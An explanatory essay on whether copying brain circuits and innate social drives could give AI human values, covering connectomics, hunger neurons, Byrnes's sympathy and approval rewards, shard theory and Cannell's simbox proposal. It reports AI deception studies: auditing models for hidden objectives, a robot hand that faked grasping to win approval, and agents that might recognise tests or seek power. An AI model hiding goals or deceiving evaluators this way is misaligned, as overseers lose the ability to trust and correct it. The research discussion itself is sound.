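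Researchers bred worms whose neurons they could activate with light and observe under a microscope. Every 30 seconds, they activated one neuron and watched how the others responded. Across 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head. Only 1,310 pairs, or 6%, passed their strict test for a reliable response. A separate test indicated that a large fraction of the directly connected pairs had no meaningful response.

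Most signals can take several routes, so the team also simulated the whole network from its wiring and compared the predicted responses with the measured ones. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones, but $R^2$, a measure of overall fit, was below 0. A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting the same average response for every pair scores 0, so the simulation did worse than a prediction that ignored the wiring. The fit improved but remained poor when a program optimized the strength and sign of each known connection.

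One reason is that a connection can have the opposite effect from the one its chemistry suggests. The temperature-sensing AFD neurons have the machinery to inhibit a neuron called AIY with the neurotransmitter glutamate, but they excite it with a neuropeptide, a small protein-like signalling molecule. Neuropeptides can also drift through the fluid between cells to neurons that have no wired connection to the sender. When Randi and colleagues activated a neuron called RID, three types of neuron responded strongly although the wiring predicted almost no response. In mutant worms that could not release neuropeptides normally, the responses were weaker or absent. The team found 53 pairs of neurons that may communicate entirely in this way.

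These numbers might differ in another animal. The genetic changes slowed the worms to about 13% of their normal crawling speed, and wrong assumptions in the simulation may explain some of the mismatch. Neuropeptides may also spread less effectively in a larger brain than in a worm's head. But the problem probably persists in mammals, since they also use neuropeptides widely.

A toy example shows how much can depend on facts that a wiring diagram omits. Suppose two neurons excite each other, and at each step both pass on $g$ times the activity they receive. If both start with activity $x_0$, then after $t$ steps each has

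$$x_t = g^t x_0.$$

If $g$ is 0.9, activity falls to 12% of its starting value after 20 steps and soon dies out. If $g$ is 1.1, it grows to 6.7 times its starting value. Both circuits have the same connectome. But someone who records one neuron and sees its activity fall from 1 to 0.9 in a single step knows $g$ and can calculate the other neuron's activity without recording it.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, developed a theory of how far this trick extends. They used a "teacher" network to represent a brain, and a "student" network with the same wiring but without the properties of the teacher's individual neurons. They adjusted the student until it matched recordings of some of the teacher's neurons, then checked how well it predicted the rest. Two of the teachers used fruit fly wiring, one from a larval movement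 circuit and the other from the system that tracks which way an adult fly is facing.

A small number of recorded neurons was enough to predict the others well above chance, whereas a student model without the wiring failed. The number of recordings needed depended on how many independent patterns the activity contained, not on the size of the network. A million neurons whose activity mostly follows ten patterns may therefore need no more recordings than a thousand such neurons, which would make a large brain easier to copy. The theory can also be used to choose which neurons to record first. Recordings fill the gap in the model with evidence from the animal, whereas Lappalainen and colleagues filled a similar gap in their fly model by training it on a task they chose.

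However, the activity behind an animal's drives may vary in many more ways than the activity behind its sense of direction. A researcher whose wiring diagram leaves out neuropeptides, which drift between neurons, could also be wrong about which neurons communicate. The makers of a running copy would know all the numbers in it because they would have put them there, but they might not know whether those numbers match the original's. If the numbers don't match, even excellent knowledge of what the original animal wanted would be of little use in understanding the copy.

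### Switching drives on and off

Researchers can find some drives, such as hunger, in a living brain. AgRP neurons in the hypothalamus respond to hormones that reflect how well nourished the body is, and they become much more active when an animal goes without food. According to *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, animals search for food and eat a great deal of it when researchers activate these neurons. Inhibiting the neurons makes animals stop eating.

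The usual technique is optogenetics, in which experimenters give chosen neurons a light-sensitive protein and then switch them on with light from an optical fibre. In *Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking*, experimenters trained mice to lick for liquid food and let them drink until they stopped on their own. Switching on the AgRP neurons then made the mice lick markedly more, in 11 sessions with four mice. In *Incretin receptor agonism rapidly inhibits AgRP neurons to suppress food intake*, stimulating these neurons partly restored eating in mice that had fasted for five hours and then received drugs that suppress appetite by imitating gut hormones.

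Other drives have similar switches. Besides the hypothalamic cells for aggression and parenting, the review *Controlling feeding behavior by chemical or gene-directed targeting in the brain* describes one group of neurons that wakes sleeping mice and another that makes them sleep more.

Several kinds of evidence agree that AgRP neurons drive hunger, which makes the case for them stronger than the case that a single transistor was a switch for *Donkey Kong*. Jonas and Kording could show only that the game would not start without that transistor. AgRP neurons become active when an animal needs food, switching them on makes a full animal eat, and switching them off makes a hungry one stop eating. They also produce different actions in different settings, such as exploring a cage or licking a spout, which we would expect from a drive but not from a circuit for chewing.

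These experiments also show that a map of connections could miss an important part of a drive. AgRP neurons release a neuropeptide called NPY. *NPY mediates the rapid feeding and glucose metabolism regulatory functions* reports that two hours of light increased feeding within 20 minutes in ordinary mice. In mice without NPY, feeding didn't increase during the first hour, and it increased less after that. Someone with the connectomes of both kinds of mouse might not have predicted this difference.

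If a copy included an accurate hypothalamus, its makers could do such experiments much faster. If it had 3,000 groups of neurons, testing each group switched on and switched off in 50 situations would take 300,000 runs. That is a lot of computing, but it needs no surgery, and every run could start from the same state. The makers would first have to get the hypothalamus right, though, and they would have to know what to measure. It is much less obvious how to measure whether a simulated person has become more compassionate than how much a mouse has eaten, particularly if an increase in friendliness would look the same.

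### Mapping the circuits behind compassion

Byrnes wants neuroscientists to find the innate circuits behind compassion before anyone works out how the cortex learns. He fears that otherwise programmers will have a powerful learning method and no idea how to make it care about people. The main obstacle is the slow pace of the work. At ten groups of neurons a year, studying the steering subsystem, where these circuits lie, could take 300 years.

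He proposes to shorten this with connectomics, the mapping of all the connections in a brain or a large part of one. Such a map wouldn't replace laboratory studies of individual groups, but it could help researchers choose which groups to study. For instance, a group that receives signals about faces and voices and sends its output towards the reward system would be a better candidate for a social drive than one that regulates body temperature. If the map narrowed the list to 100 groups, the same laboratories could study them all in ten years. (The 100 is invented, and nobody knows how far a map would narrow the search.)

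Byrnes admits that a connectome won't by itself show which cells produce compassion, but he says he has ideas about what to look for. His plan therefore differs from the microchip exercise, whose methods had no theory to guide them. He would also like maps that record each neuron's neuropeptides and receptors, which would help trace the kind of signal that Randi and colleagues found outside the worm's wiring. E11 Bio, a Californian research organisation, has told him that its mapping technology should be able to record them.

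Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, also argue for mapping whole mammalian brains, because existing samples of cortex leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social life. They think those structures could offer clues about how to design reward functions for AI. They contrast this with the way companies train language models on people's approval and disapproval, which shapes a model's outward behavior but seems to affect its internal drives less.

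The map would probably have to be of a human brain. Byrnes suspects that the drives behind human social life differ in important ways even from a chimpanzee's, so a mouse could be a poor guide. Experimenters also can't implant optical fibres in healthy people to test which cells produce kindness, so they would have to rely more on the map and on theory than they did for hunger. Byrnes has written that it isn't crazy to hope for the connectome of a whole primate brain in the 2020s and of a human brain in the 2030s. A software engineer who works on connectomics at Princeton replied that expecting even a mouse connectome in about a decade would be somewhat optimistic, because imaging methods don't yet scale and people still have to correct the maps by hand.

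Mapping brains might also help people build dangerous AI sooner. Byrnes thinks the risk is small but not zero. He argues that a connectome of the cortex mostly shows what a brain has learned and only indirectly shows how it learns, and that thousands of studies already describe the cortex in detail. A large map would add most in the hypothalamus, because its circuits are so varied.

One critic doubts that such research can be both safe and sufficient. The critic argues that Byrnes's work on reward functions is safe to publish because it avoids the question of how intelligence works, but that until someone answers that question, nobody can ensure that a mind's goals will survive as it learns and changes itself. Byrnes replies that we don't demand this guarantee of our descendants. We try to give them good dispositions and accept that we can't predict what they will decide. I find it hard to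 see how either side could be refuted before anyone has built a capable system with copied social drives. But Byrnes's analogy is weaker for a single machine with far more power than everyone else, because our descendants will be able to restrain one another.

### Concepts without labels

A drive such as hunger has a fairly fixed place in the brain, so finding the neurons involved in one mouse helps researchers find them in another. Learned values are harder to locate because they involve the cortex's unlabelled concepts, which Byrnes pictures as a vast number of entries like "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184". Another copy with a different history might store the same idea as pattern 12, or might not have it at all.

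Part of a learned value may be easy to read. The system in the earlier calculation about taking and sharing kept an estimate of how rewarding each action was, and its makers could look up those estimates at any time. In a more complicated system, they might find that pattern 387294 greatly raises the reward the system expects. They would then know how strongly the system values whatever the pattern represents, but not what the pattern represents.

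Labeling a pattern by when it becomes active is the obvious method, but it can mislead. The same method made transistors appear to be tuned to the brightness of the screen. Suppose a copied cortex has a million patterns, and its makers want to find the one that represents smiling. They show it faces and look for patterns that are active only when a face smiles. If each unrelated pattern has a one in a thousand chance of passing by coincidence, about 1,000 of them will pass. A second, independent test with the same false-positive rate would leave about one, so more testing can remove coincidental matches.

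Concepts that usually occur together are harder to tell apart. If happy people smile in every test, the tests can't distinguish a pattern for "this person is happy" from a pattern for smiles. To do that, the makers need examples of miserable people smiling and happy people not smiling. As with tests of behaviour, they have to think of the alternative before they can test for it.

Researchers have a great advantage over an outside observer because they can change the pattern itself. If they switch off the suspected smile pattern and the system still helps people but stops trying to make them grin, that is good evidence of what the pattern does. Such tests are the closest anyone could come to repeating the hunger experiments with a learned value. But switching off a concept cleanly could be difficult, because it may be spread over many neurons that also take part in other concepts.

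If the system has learned a human language, its makers could record its activity when it reads the word "honesty" and look for the same activity when it decides whether to lie. This would help, but the pattern they found might represent appearing honest rather than being honest. Byrnes thinks a learner will pick up how to appear honest more easily than honesty itself, because other people react immediately to how it appears. The system also keeps learning, so a label that was correct at first could be wrong a few months later.

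### Hiding a goal on purpose

Jonas and Kording recommend testing methods on artificial systems whose workings are known. To test a method for finding goals, researchers can secretly give a system a goal and see whether other people can find it. This has been tried on language models, including in 2025, when Marks and colleagues had teams search a model for a hidden objective. Auditors can read nearly everything a language model does, since it acts mainly by producing text. A copied cortex that controls a body would be harder to audit, and one made from an adult's brain would come without a full record of the experiences that shaped it.

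The makers of a copied cortex could still run their own version. They might train ten copies, each with one of four reward functions picked at random, and give auditors the copies and a description of the four goals that the training should produce. An auditor who guessed would be right about a quarter of the time. The probability of guessing at least nine out of ten correctly is

$$10 \times 0.25^9 \times 0.75 + 0.25^{10} \approx 0.00003,$$

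so a score of nine would show that the auditors' methods detect something real. It would be a generous test, because nobody will have a list of four possibilities for a system whose goals are truly unknown. A goal that someone plants on purpose may also be tidier than one that develops over years of varied experience.

The goal that researchers record for a system and use to grade an auditor's answer could also be wrong. The researchers who trained an agent to open chests would have recorded its goal as opening chests, and they would have marked an auditor wrong for correctly reporting that its goal was to collect keys.

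## Whether copied innate drives would bring human values with them

Auditors try to identify a system's goals after it has learned them. The makers of a brain-copied AI could safely know less about its goals if they had good reason to trust the process that formed them. Parents rely on this kind of trust. They can't list what their baby daughter will want at thirty, but they can be confident that she won't want to turn the world into paperclips, because she has much the same innate drives as other people.

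### The argument from inheritance

Human values grow out of innate drives as people learn about the world, and nobody has managed to write a complete list of them. If engineers gave a machine the same drives and a brain that learns in the same way, it would probably develop values like ours, including ones the engineers would have forgotten to specify. They would have to copy the drives accurately, but they wouldn't need to know every value in advance, as they would if they wrote a reward function from scratch.

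In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, a 2026 post, Byrnes adds that people are proof that the approach can work, if anything can. If people can bring about a good future, a sufficiently human-like machine should be able to too. If they can't, we are in trouble whether or not anyone builds the machine.

Someone who accepts this argument can agree with the original wiki entry that the system's goals are unknown and still deny that the system is unsafe. But the argument depends on how closely the machine resembles people. If it resembled them in every respect, everything we know about human conduct would apply to it, but Byrnes doesn't expect that. A machine is unlikely to grow up with a human body in a human community, it might have ten times as many virtual neurons as a person, and nobody is likely to copy the social circuits perfectly. He thinks a more realistic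 hope is to understand the 20% of the circuitry that accounts for 80% of human social behaviour.

If the copy were imperfect, its makers would need to understand how drives and experience combine to produce moral feelings well enough to predict what a different combination would produce. That would take a textbook's worth of knowledge that nobody has written down.

### Whether intelligence needs social drives

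Jilk, Herd and colleagues (2017) argue in *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety* that reasoning from human psychology is both appropriate and crucial for AI that imitates the essential computations of human cognition. They don't think the warning often given by people who write about AI risk, against expecting a machine to think like a person, applies to such a system. They also suggest that drives which promote social interaction may be essential for developing cognitive abilities and could help make the system friendly to humans.

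Their view of human psychology has since gained some support. *Bounded Alignment* (2025) argues that expectations about the safety of general AI should draw much more on animals and humans, the only general intelligences that exist. This reasoning is much less useful for a copied cortex with an invented reward function, because such a system might share people's biases but not their desires.

The suggestion about cognitive abilities matters more for safety. If intelligence requires social drives, a company in a hurry couldn't save time by leaving them out, because its brain-copied AI wouldn't be capable without them. Byrnes disagrees with the strong version of this claim, since the drives he counts as necessary in *Two subsystems* don't include kindness to one's friends. A learner might need some interest in people, but it could have that interest without being kind, as a con man does.

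Besides the high-functioning sociopaths he points to, language models offer some evidence for his view. According to *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually*, the innate mechanisms that create and preserve human social behaviour are weak or absent in every AI system so far, yet language models write and reason well. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the models learn from text by people who had social drives. A machine that had to learn from its own experience might need those drives more. So Jilk and colleagues could be right that a brain-copied AI needs some attraction to people, but there is little reason to think it would also need to care about them.

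### Two co-authors who disagree

One of the four people who wrote the 2017 paper, apparently Seth Herd, also wrote *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually*. He still endorses much of the paper's logic but not its "rather optimistic conclusions", which he says he only half accepted at the time as a compromise with his co-authors. In a comment below the post, he gives two reasons why he no longer thinks the approach is adequate, even for a fairly human-like AI. Such a system probably won't have human social instincts, because they are hard to reverse-engineer. Even if it does, people are not reliably good outside their particular social setting, and an AI wouldn't share that setting.

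The inheritance argument is about a good copy of the drives, and Herd doubts that anyone will make one because reverse-engineering them is so difficult. That makes the argument less useful but doesn't refute it. His point about social settings is a stronger objection, because it applies even to a perfect copy. He cites slavery and genocide. He thinks that psychopathic leaders may help to start such atrocities but that many people with ordinary instincts join in. Some persuade themselves that the victims started it or aren't really human, and others fear what will happen to their families if they refuse.

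Jilk is much more hopeful. In *Develop Anthropomorphic AGI to Save Humanity from Itself*, he recommends building AI that is human-like throughout and raising it much like a child. He says we can't know what goals it would have, any more than we know what our children will want as adults, and the best we can hope for is that it will keep the goal of preserving humanity.

Jilk doesn't regard the lack of a simple, readable goal as a defect. Human values are complicated and changeable, and we call someone who pursues a single aim without mercy a sociopath. Bostrom thought neuromorphic AI might be the most dangerous kind, but Jilk believes that judgement dates from a time when researchers still hoped to prove an AI safe. If no design can be proven safe, familiarity with human minds becomes an advantage, and Jilk calls this a "devil you know" strategy.

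One reader of the essay replied that a mind could be very close to human and still be dangerous. Given how much possible minds could differ, a person with paranoid delusions is extremely similar to a sane one. A laboratory can dismiss an employee who has lost touch with reality, and colleagues can stop one another from seizing power, but neither would help much against a machine that thinks millions of times faster than they do. Its makers would therefore have to produce a mind like that of a sane and decent person, not just any humanlike mind.

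### What Byrnes would copy

Byrnes calls his version of the idea "social-instinct AGI". Researchers would work out how the innate circuits behind human social life operate, then build an edited version into the system's reward function. He contrasts this with "controlled AGI", whose makers choose its goals in advance and train it to pursue them. He is currently much more pessimistic about controlled AGI, although he has recommended research on both.

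His theory divides the relevant rewards into four kinds, by whether your brain is treating another person as a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about you. A "friend" here can be anyone your brain responds to as one, including an idol.

| Reward | What triggers it | Desire it produces | Would he include it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy Reward | A friend seems happy or unhappy | To see friends happy | Yes |
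| Approval Reward | A friend seems pleased or displeased while thinking about you | To be liked, admired and proud of yourself | Yes |
| Schadenfreude Reward | An enemy seems happy or unhappy | To see enemies suffer | No |
| Provocation Reward | An enemy seems pleased or displeased while thinking about you | To pick fights | No |

Byrnes thinks a single circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem produces all four. As he describes it in *Social drives 1*, the circuit has a setting that runs from friend to enemy, and the bodily arousal a person feels on seeing someone multiplies the effect, so the feelings of important people count for more. A simple formula for Sympathy Reward would be

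$$r_{\text{sympathy}} = f \times a \times p,$$

where $f$ is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, $a$ is arousal, and $p$ is how happy the other person seems, with a negative value for suffering. (Byrnes suspects that behaviour also changes more abruptly when $f$ crosses zero.)

The product $f \times a$ serves as the weight $w$ in the earlier calculation about taking and sharing. Taking gave the system 10 and the other person −8, while sharing gave the system 6 and the other person 5. Suppose $f$ is 1, $a$ is 0.5, and the other person's happiness matches their payoff. Taking is then worth $10 - 4 = 6$ and sharing is worth $6 + 2.5 = 8.5$, so the system shares. If it comes to see the other person as an enemy, $f$ becomes −1. Taking is then worth $10 + 4 = 14$ and sharing is worth $6 - 2.5 = 3.5$, so the system takes and enjoys the harm it does.

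There is another way for sympathy to fail. The reward depends on how the other person *seems*, so a system that takes everything and looks away gets 10 with nothing subtracted. This beats the 8.5 it would get from sharing. To make sharing better than taking and looking away, the weight would have to satisfy

$$6 + 5w > 10, \quad\text{so}\quad w > 0.8.$$

People do this as well. Byrnes says that sympathy makes another person's suffering unpleasant, which gives us a reason to relieve it but also to avoid noticing it. We can look elsewhere, decide that the sufferer is an enemy, unimportant or not quite a person, or convince ourselves that they are fine. For him, the puzzle is why anyone ever pays attention to a suffering friend. Part of his answer is Approval Reward, which makes it pleasant to think of oneself as compassionate. In the example, sharing is again the preferred option if this pleasure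 adds more than 1.5 to its value.

The two rewards also restrain each other in a more important way. Sympathy Reward by itself favours pleasure, whatever the person wants. It would give a system some reason to slip a perfect antidepressant into an unhappy man's drink, or to put him in a machine that simulates a happier life. Byrnes thinks most people recoil from this because of Approval Reward, which leads them to respect other people's preferences and take pride in following social norms. A copy with sympathy but no wish for approval could therefore try to make people happy in ways that few of them would welcome.

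### How a thought can trigger a drive

Since the steering subsystem can't refer to the concepts people think with, it isn't obvious how an innate drive could respond to the news that a friend on another continent is unhappy. Beren Millidge, another AI researcher, has suggested that empathy arises naturally from how brains learn what is rewarding, without a specially evolved mechanism. Someone who has learned that his own pain is bad might generalise to other people's pain. If so, a copied cortex could acquire some empathy even if its makers left out every social drive.

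Byrnes disputes this in *Against empathy-by-default*. Brains are good at attaching different feelings to similar things, as anyone knows who likes feta and dislikes tofu. In *Social drives 1*, he adds that a desire lasts only if it keeps predicting reward. Suppose a system expects a reward of −10 from seeing another person in pain, because the sight resembles its own pain. It then finds that the sight costs it nothing. With the learning rule used earlier and $\alpha$ set to 0.1, its estimate after 20 such experiences is

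$$-10 \times 0.9^{20} \approx -1.2.$$

The system has nearly stopped minding.

Byrnes proposes that people keep caring about an absent friend's suffering because the brain generalises before it issues the reward. When you see a large spider, an innate detector triggers a bad feeling. When you shut your eyes, the detector no longer responds, but another part of the brain has learned to predict its response from your thoughts alone. That prediction triggers a real bad feeling, so you don't learn that closing your eyes makes spiders harmless. In the same way, the thought of an absent friend's suffering could trigger a real punishment, and the concern would persist.

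If Byrnes is right about this, the order of processing matters as well as the list of drives. Engineers could install a sympathy reward that responds correctly to a crying face but connect it at the wrong stage, and end up with a system that stops caring about the person when it can't see them.

### Editing the human set

Byrnes would like to copy human drives selectively, leaving out teenage angst, bloodlust and the pursuit of status as well as the enemy rewards. He believes the circuits for spite and compassion are separable, so programmers could turn spite down and compassion up, but he expects side effects. He admits that other good and bad drives may be inseparable.

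Byrnes's own theory suggests that leaving out the enemy rewards could have a side effect. In the comments on *Social drives 2*, a reader objected that Approval Reward explains why people follow norms but not why they began to punish those who don't. Byrnes replied with an example of two sisters who want different food for dinner. Each makes the other's evening worse, so each begins to treat the other as an enemy, which includes anger and punishment. Everyone learns to recognise this pattern. Later, someone who wants to impress an honest friend can do so by getting angry at a liar. If this is how people come to enforce norms, a machine without the enemy rewards might be less willing to confront cheats. It could still learn to imitate anger to win approval, so the loss might be small, but its size is unknown.

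Some good traits may also depend on drives that have nothing to do with other people. Byrnes says he is unusually scrupulous about honesty, partly because he dislikes being confused. He enjoys understanding things, so he admires people who explain them well, and because he wants the approval of people he admires, he takes pride in being clear and truthful himself. A copy with the right social drives but a different attitude to confusion might not develop the same pride. Byrnes calls the plan to make a machine honest this way "crazy and convoluted", but he is encouraged that studying people has suggested a method nobody would have invented otherwise.

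Installing the drives would take more than copying wiring, because the program has to connect a reward to concepts of human emotions that the system has not yet learned. Byrnes leans towards letting the system watch many people, perhaps on video, and then finding and labelling the concepts it has formed. That is the same difficult task as reading learned values from a brain's activity. It requires the makers to know some of what is in the system's mind, which the inheritance argument seemed to make unnecessary. Byrnes also considers giving the system human-like emotions, so that it could recognise people's emotions by comparison with its own, but he notes that nobody has a complete working model of human emotions to copy.

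### The state of the neuroscience

Byrnes started from general principles of how brains learn, worked out a circuit that could produce compassion, and then compared its expected effects with everyday life. The theory explains some odd facts. People often feel better after relieving someone's suffering than they did before they knew about it, which would be surprising if they felt only relief. Approval Reward can supply the extra pleasure. The theory also offers a reason why people put more blame on someone who helps a little than on someone who never got involved. We learn to judge how much others care by watching them with people in need, and we learn nothing from those who stay away.

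There is little direct evidence for the circuit. Byrnes says the neurons behind the friend-enemy setting are "not yet known to science". He guesses that they form two groups that inhibit each other, like the AgRP neurons behind hunger and a neighbouring group behind fullness. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), which presents the theory, is a preprint that reached its third version in May. Byrnes wrote that the examples in an earlier post, *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, were meant only to "gesture at the kinds of algorithms" researchers should look for.

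The known rodent cells for aggression, parenting and sociability make it plausible that people have comparable circuits for other social drives, but they don't show that this particular circuit exists. Checking in humans would be hard. In an interview with the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a researcher said that the hypothalamus is very small and doesn't show up readily in functional magnetic resonance imaging, a standard way to see activity in a living human brain.

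Everyday examples can also count against the theory. A commenter on *Social drives 1* points out that we may feel real compassion for an injured enemy soldier while still opposing him, although the theory seems to predict satisfaction. Byrnes has said of a related case that we can see the same person as a friend one moment and an enemy the next, depending on what we pay attention to. Perhaps seeing the soldier's wound makes us stop thinking of him as an enemy. This reply is sensible, but if a shift of attention can explain both sympathy and its absence, anecdotes will rarely prove the theory wrong. To test it, researchers would have to find the neurons involved and change their activity.

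### What happens when a part is missing or different

Psychopathy shows that a nearly complete human brain can lack concern for others. Scientific American's *The Good and Bad of Empathy* divides empathy into sharing another person's feelings, understanding them, and being motivated to help. Someone with psychopathic traits may understand feelings well enough to exploit them. A copied cortex could plausibly learn the same understanding, and it might do as well as someone who cares about others on a test that measured only whether it knew what people feel.

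It isn't clear which part of the brain makes the difference, or whether any single part does. Byrnes suggests, with low confidence, that people diagnosed with antisocial personality disorder fall into two groups, one with something like an anger disorder and the other with unusually low bodily arousal. In the formula for Sympathy Reward, low arousal means a small $a$. If he is right about the low-arousal group, their brains could contain every part of the sympathy circuit and still produce very little sympathy. A map of connections might not reveal this problem, and engineers who copied every part could reproduce it by setting $a$ too low.

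Making the system as sensitive as possible to others' distress wouldn't be a safe precaution. Byrnes compares another person's distress to litter in a park. Someone who is bothered by a single wrapper may pick it up, but if the ground is covered in stinking rubbish, he will probably walk to another part of the park. Likewise, a person who finds others' pain unbearable may shut them out instead of helping. Byrnes generally prefers to explain personality differences within a culture by the strength of people's innate drives. If that's correct, copying the drives would shape the system's values, as the inheritance argument requires, but the makers would also have to get the strengths right.

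Brain damage shows that good conduct also depends on the cortex. Damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the prefrontal cortex just above the eyes, can leave people compulsive, unable to plan and less sympathetic. In 1999, Anderson and colleagues described two adults who had suffered prefrontal damage in infancy. They had normal basic cognitive abilities, but their social behaviour was severely impaired and they reasoned poorly about moral questions. People who suffer similar damage as adults often behave badly too, but they can usually still say what would be right.

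The two patients' injuries were to the prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain that learns, not to the hypothalamus or brainstem. It seems that intact innate drives weren't enough for them to acquire ordinary moral understanding, though two patients are too few to settle much. A copy with perfect drives but a badly copied prefrontal cortex might have the same trouble. Its makers could easily miss this if they judged the copy by intelligence tests, since the patients' injuries would hardly have affected their scores on such tests. The cases are also evidence against the idea that a mind must develop normal social behaviour to become intelligent.

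The textbook chapter *Emotions, Aggression, and Stress* describes an older experiment in which researchers surgically separated the cortex of cats from the rest of the nervous system. A harmless touch on the tail then made the cats claw, bite and hiss, a reaction known as "sham rage". The researchers concluded that the cortex normally restrains such emotions. A brain copy with an accurate hypothalamus and cortex but faulty connections between them might therefore react in ways that no healthy animal would.

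A 2023 finding is more encouraging for imperfect copies. Prairie voles born without the receptor for the hormone oxytocin still form lasting pair bonds. Earlier work on rodents had linked such bonds to oxytocin, which acts together with dopamine in the striatum. A brain can evidently keep a social behaviour without a part that scientists thought was essential to the drive behind it.

But these voles had developed without the receptor, and other mechanisms may have compensated for its absence as they grew. If an engineer deleted a part from a scan of an adult brain, the copy would have no such chance to adjust. The voles also show how easily a team could copy the wrong thing. Before 2023, a team that wanted its machine to form attachments might well have carefully reproduced the oxytocin receptor and left out whatever allows voles to bond without it.

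## Whether a human upbringing would give the copy human values

People learn many moral beliefs and customs from parents, friends and books. Nobody is born believing that slavery is wrong, for example. A team that couldn't work out how to copy human drives might therefore hope to rely on upbringing instead. If a machine learned as a brain does and grew up among people, perhaps it would acquire their values much as a child does. In this version of the inheritance argument, the approach requires less neuroscience than copying the social drives, because the makers would reproduce a way of learning and leave most of the rest to experience.

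### Shards

In 2022, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory, one account of how experience produces values. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of someone whose friend smiles at her. The smile activates her brain's reward system, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit or to tell a joke. After many smiles she has something like a friendship shard, which makes her favour plans that involve her friend. Her other shards favour other plans, and what she does depends on how strongly each shard influences her at that moment.

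Pope and Turner, like Byrnes, doubt that genes can refer directly to concepts the brain has yet to learn, such as death. But Byrnes thinks evolution supplied a great many specialised circuits, while they put more weight on a general learning process guided by some fairly simple innate rewards.

If they are right, the makers of a brain-copied AI might not need to give it an elaborate set of drives. Unlike any parent, the makers could also set the rewards themselves and reinforce cooperation whenever they saw it. AXRP (2023), a podcast that interviewed Pope, describes shard theory as a perspective that focuses on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime.

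The people raising the copy would have to see its behavior accurately. In one well-known case, a robot hand learned to win human approval by placing itself in front of the camera so that it only appeared to hold an object. Defenders of shard theory reply that human values also develop through rewards that depend partly on other people's reactions, so an argument that such rewards always breed deceit would imply that human upbringing does too. That is fair, but people mostly learn from rough equals, who are hard to deceive for long, and a machine might not have such teachers.

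Under shard theory, a friend's smile reinforces a learner's behavior only if the learner's brain treats smiles as rewarding, so human company alone may not give the copy human values. If a copied cortex had a reward function that counted only profit, a childhood among cheerful people might teach it to joke with customers only as a way to increase profit.

### Growing up in a simulated world

In his 2022 essay *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, Jacob Cannell suggested a way to connect what a machine learns about others to what it wants. "LOVE" stands for "learning other's values or empowerment", and a simbox is a simulated world sealed off from the real one. Small societies of brain-like agents would grow up in the simbox, where they would have to cooperate and compete to survive.

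Cannell thinks these agents would learn one another's values without special effort by their makers, because an agent can't predict what its neighbours will do unless it understands what they want. Making an agent care about its neighbours is harder, because the makers need to connect its learned concept of a neighbour's welfare to the part that scores its own plans, and they can't know in advance which neurons will hold that concept.

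Cannell's solution is "correlation-guided proxy matching", which he thinks evolution also used. Suppose an agent has an innate circuit that crudely detects smiles. As the agent grows up, it learns a much better representation of happiness, which tends to be active when the crude detector is. This correlation allows the innate circuit to find the learned concept and connect to it, so the agent can then respond to a neighbour's happiness even when the neighbour isn't smiling. Engineers could also take a shortcut that evolution never had, by raising some agents, finding the relevant neurons with debugging tools, and building a trimmed copy of them into the next generation.

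An agent can't care about others until it understands them, so it first needs another reason to learn. Cannell would give it curiosity and a drive for "empowerment", which roughly means having many options in the future. He admits that a mind with only this drive would be dangerous, so concern for others has to take over by the time the agent is fully grown. If it didn't, the agent would become a capable adult that wanted to keep its options open, which is what people who worry about instrumental convergence expect.

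Human judges would score the agents' conduct and could inspect their thoughts. In one of the final tests, an agent that had won control of its world would choose between keeping that power permanently and giving up its life to bring everyone else back. The worlds would be technologically primitive, usually with magic in place of machines, so their inhabitants would lack the concepts needed to suspect a simulation. Cannell worries more about religion, because an agent that expects judgement after death has a selfish reason to behave well. He would therefore prefer worlds where nobody holds such beliefs.

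Simbox testing is an ingenious answer to the problem of systems that recognise tests, but it makes the tests very different from the job. A company would eventually want its machine to work in the real world and know about computers. If it released an agent that grew up in a simbox, the agent would discover that its whole childhood had been an experiment, and nobody knows how it would react. If the company instead raised a new agent of the same design in the real world, that agent would have a different childhood from the agent that passed the tests.

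Cannell and Byrnes disagree about how much has to be innate. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes says proxy matching is "very much on the right track" but thinks that people have an innate drive for status. Cannell replies that children learn to seek status because their parents' opinions affect what they can do. But even Cannell, the more optimistic of the two, doesn't claim that people start with only curiosity. When Byrnes guessed that a full description of the human reward function would take thousands of lines of simplified code, Cannell said that sounded reasonable.

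### The lever and the machinery

In *Detached Lever Fallacy*, Yudkowsky objects to relying on upbringing to give an AI human values. The title refers to an old television story in which a captain removes a lever from the bridge of an alien ship, installs it in his own, and gains the aliens' power to fly through asteroids. Yudkowsky argues that people who want to give an AI loving parents make the captain's mistake of taking the lever without the machinery it operates. Parental kindness affects a child through machinery that took millions of years to evolve.

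Yudkowsky compares upbringing to cold weather. An animal that grows a thicker coat in the cold needs more inherited machinery than one that always grows a thick coat, because it also has to sense the cold and connect that sense to the growth of its fur. This is true even though the cold seems to produce the coat. In the same way, a creature that becomes kind if its parents are kind needs more built into it than one that is always kind. Yudkowsky concludes that programmers who can't write unconditional kindness certainly can't write the conditional sort, and that a paperclip maximiser raised by loving parents would still grow up to maximise paperclips.

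That conclusion doesn't follow for a brain-copied AI, because its makers might copy machinery they could never have written. Likewise, the captain would have done much better to copy the whole alien ship. Yudkowsky accepts that silicon could in principle run the same machinery as a brain, but he thinks it would be stupid to build an AI that tests its social boundaries the way a naughty child does.

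The blogger Scott Alexander pressed Yudkowsky on this in a chatroom conversation that they later published. As they discuss, a child whose parents punish him for stealing could learn "don't steal" or "don't get caught stealing", and most children learn at least some of the former. Alexander suggested that this could happen without innate morality, because a five-year-old is bad at judging when he will get away with stealing. "Never steal" therefore works better for him, and he may never reconsider it.

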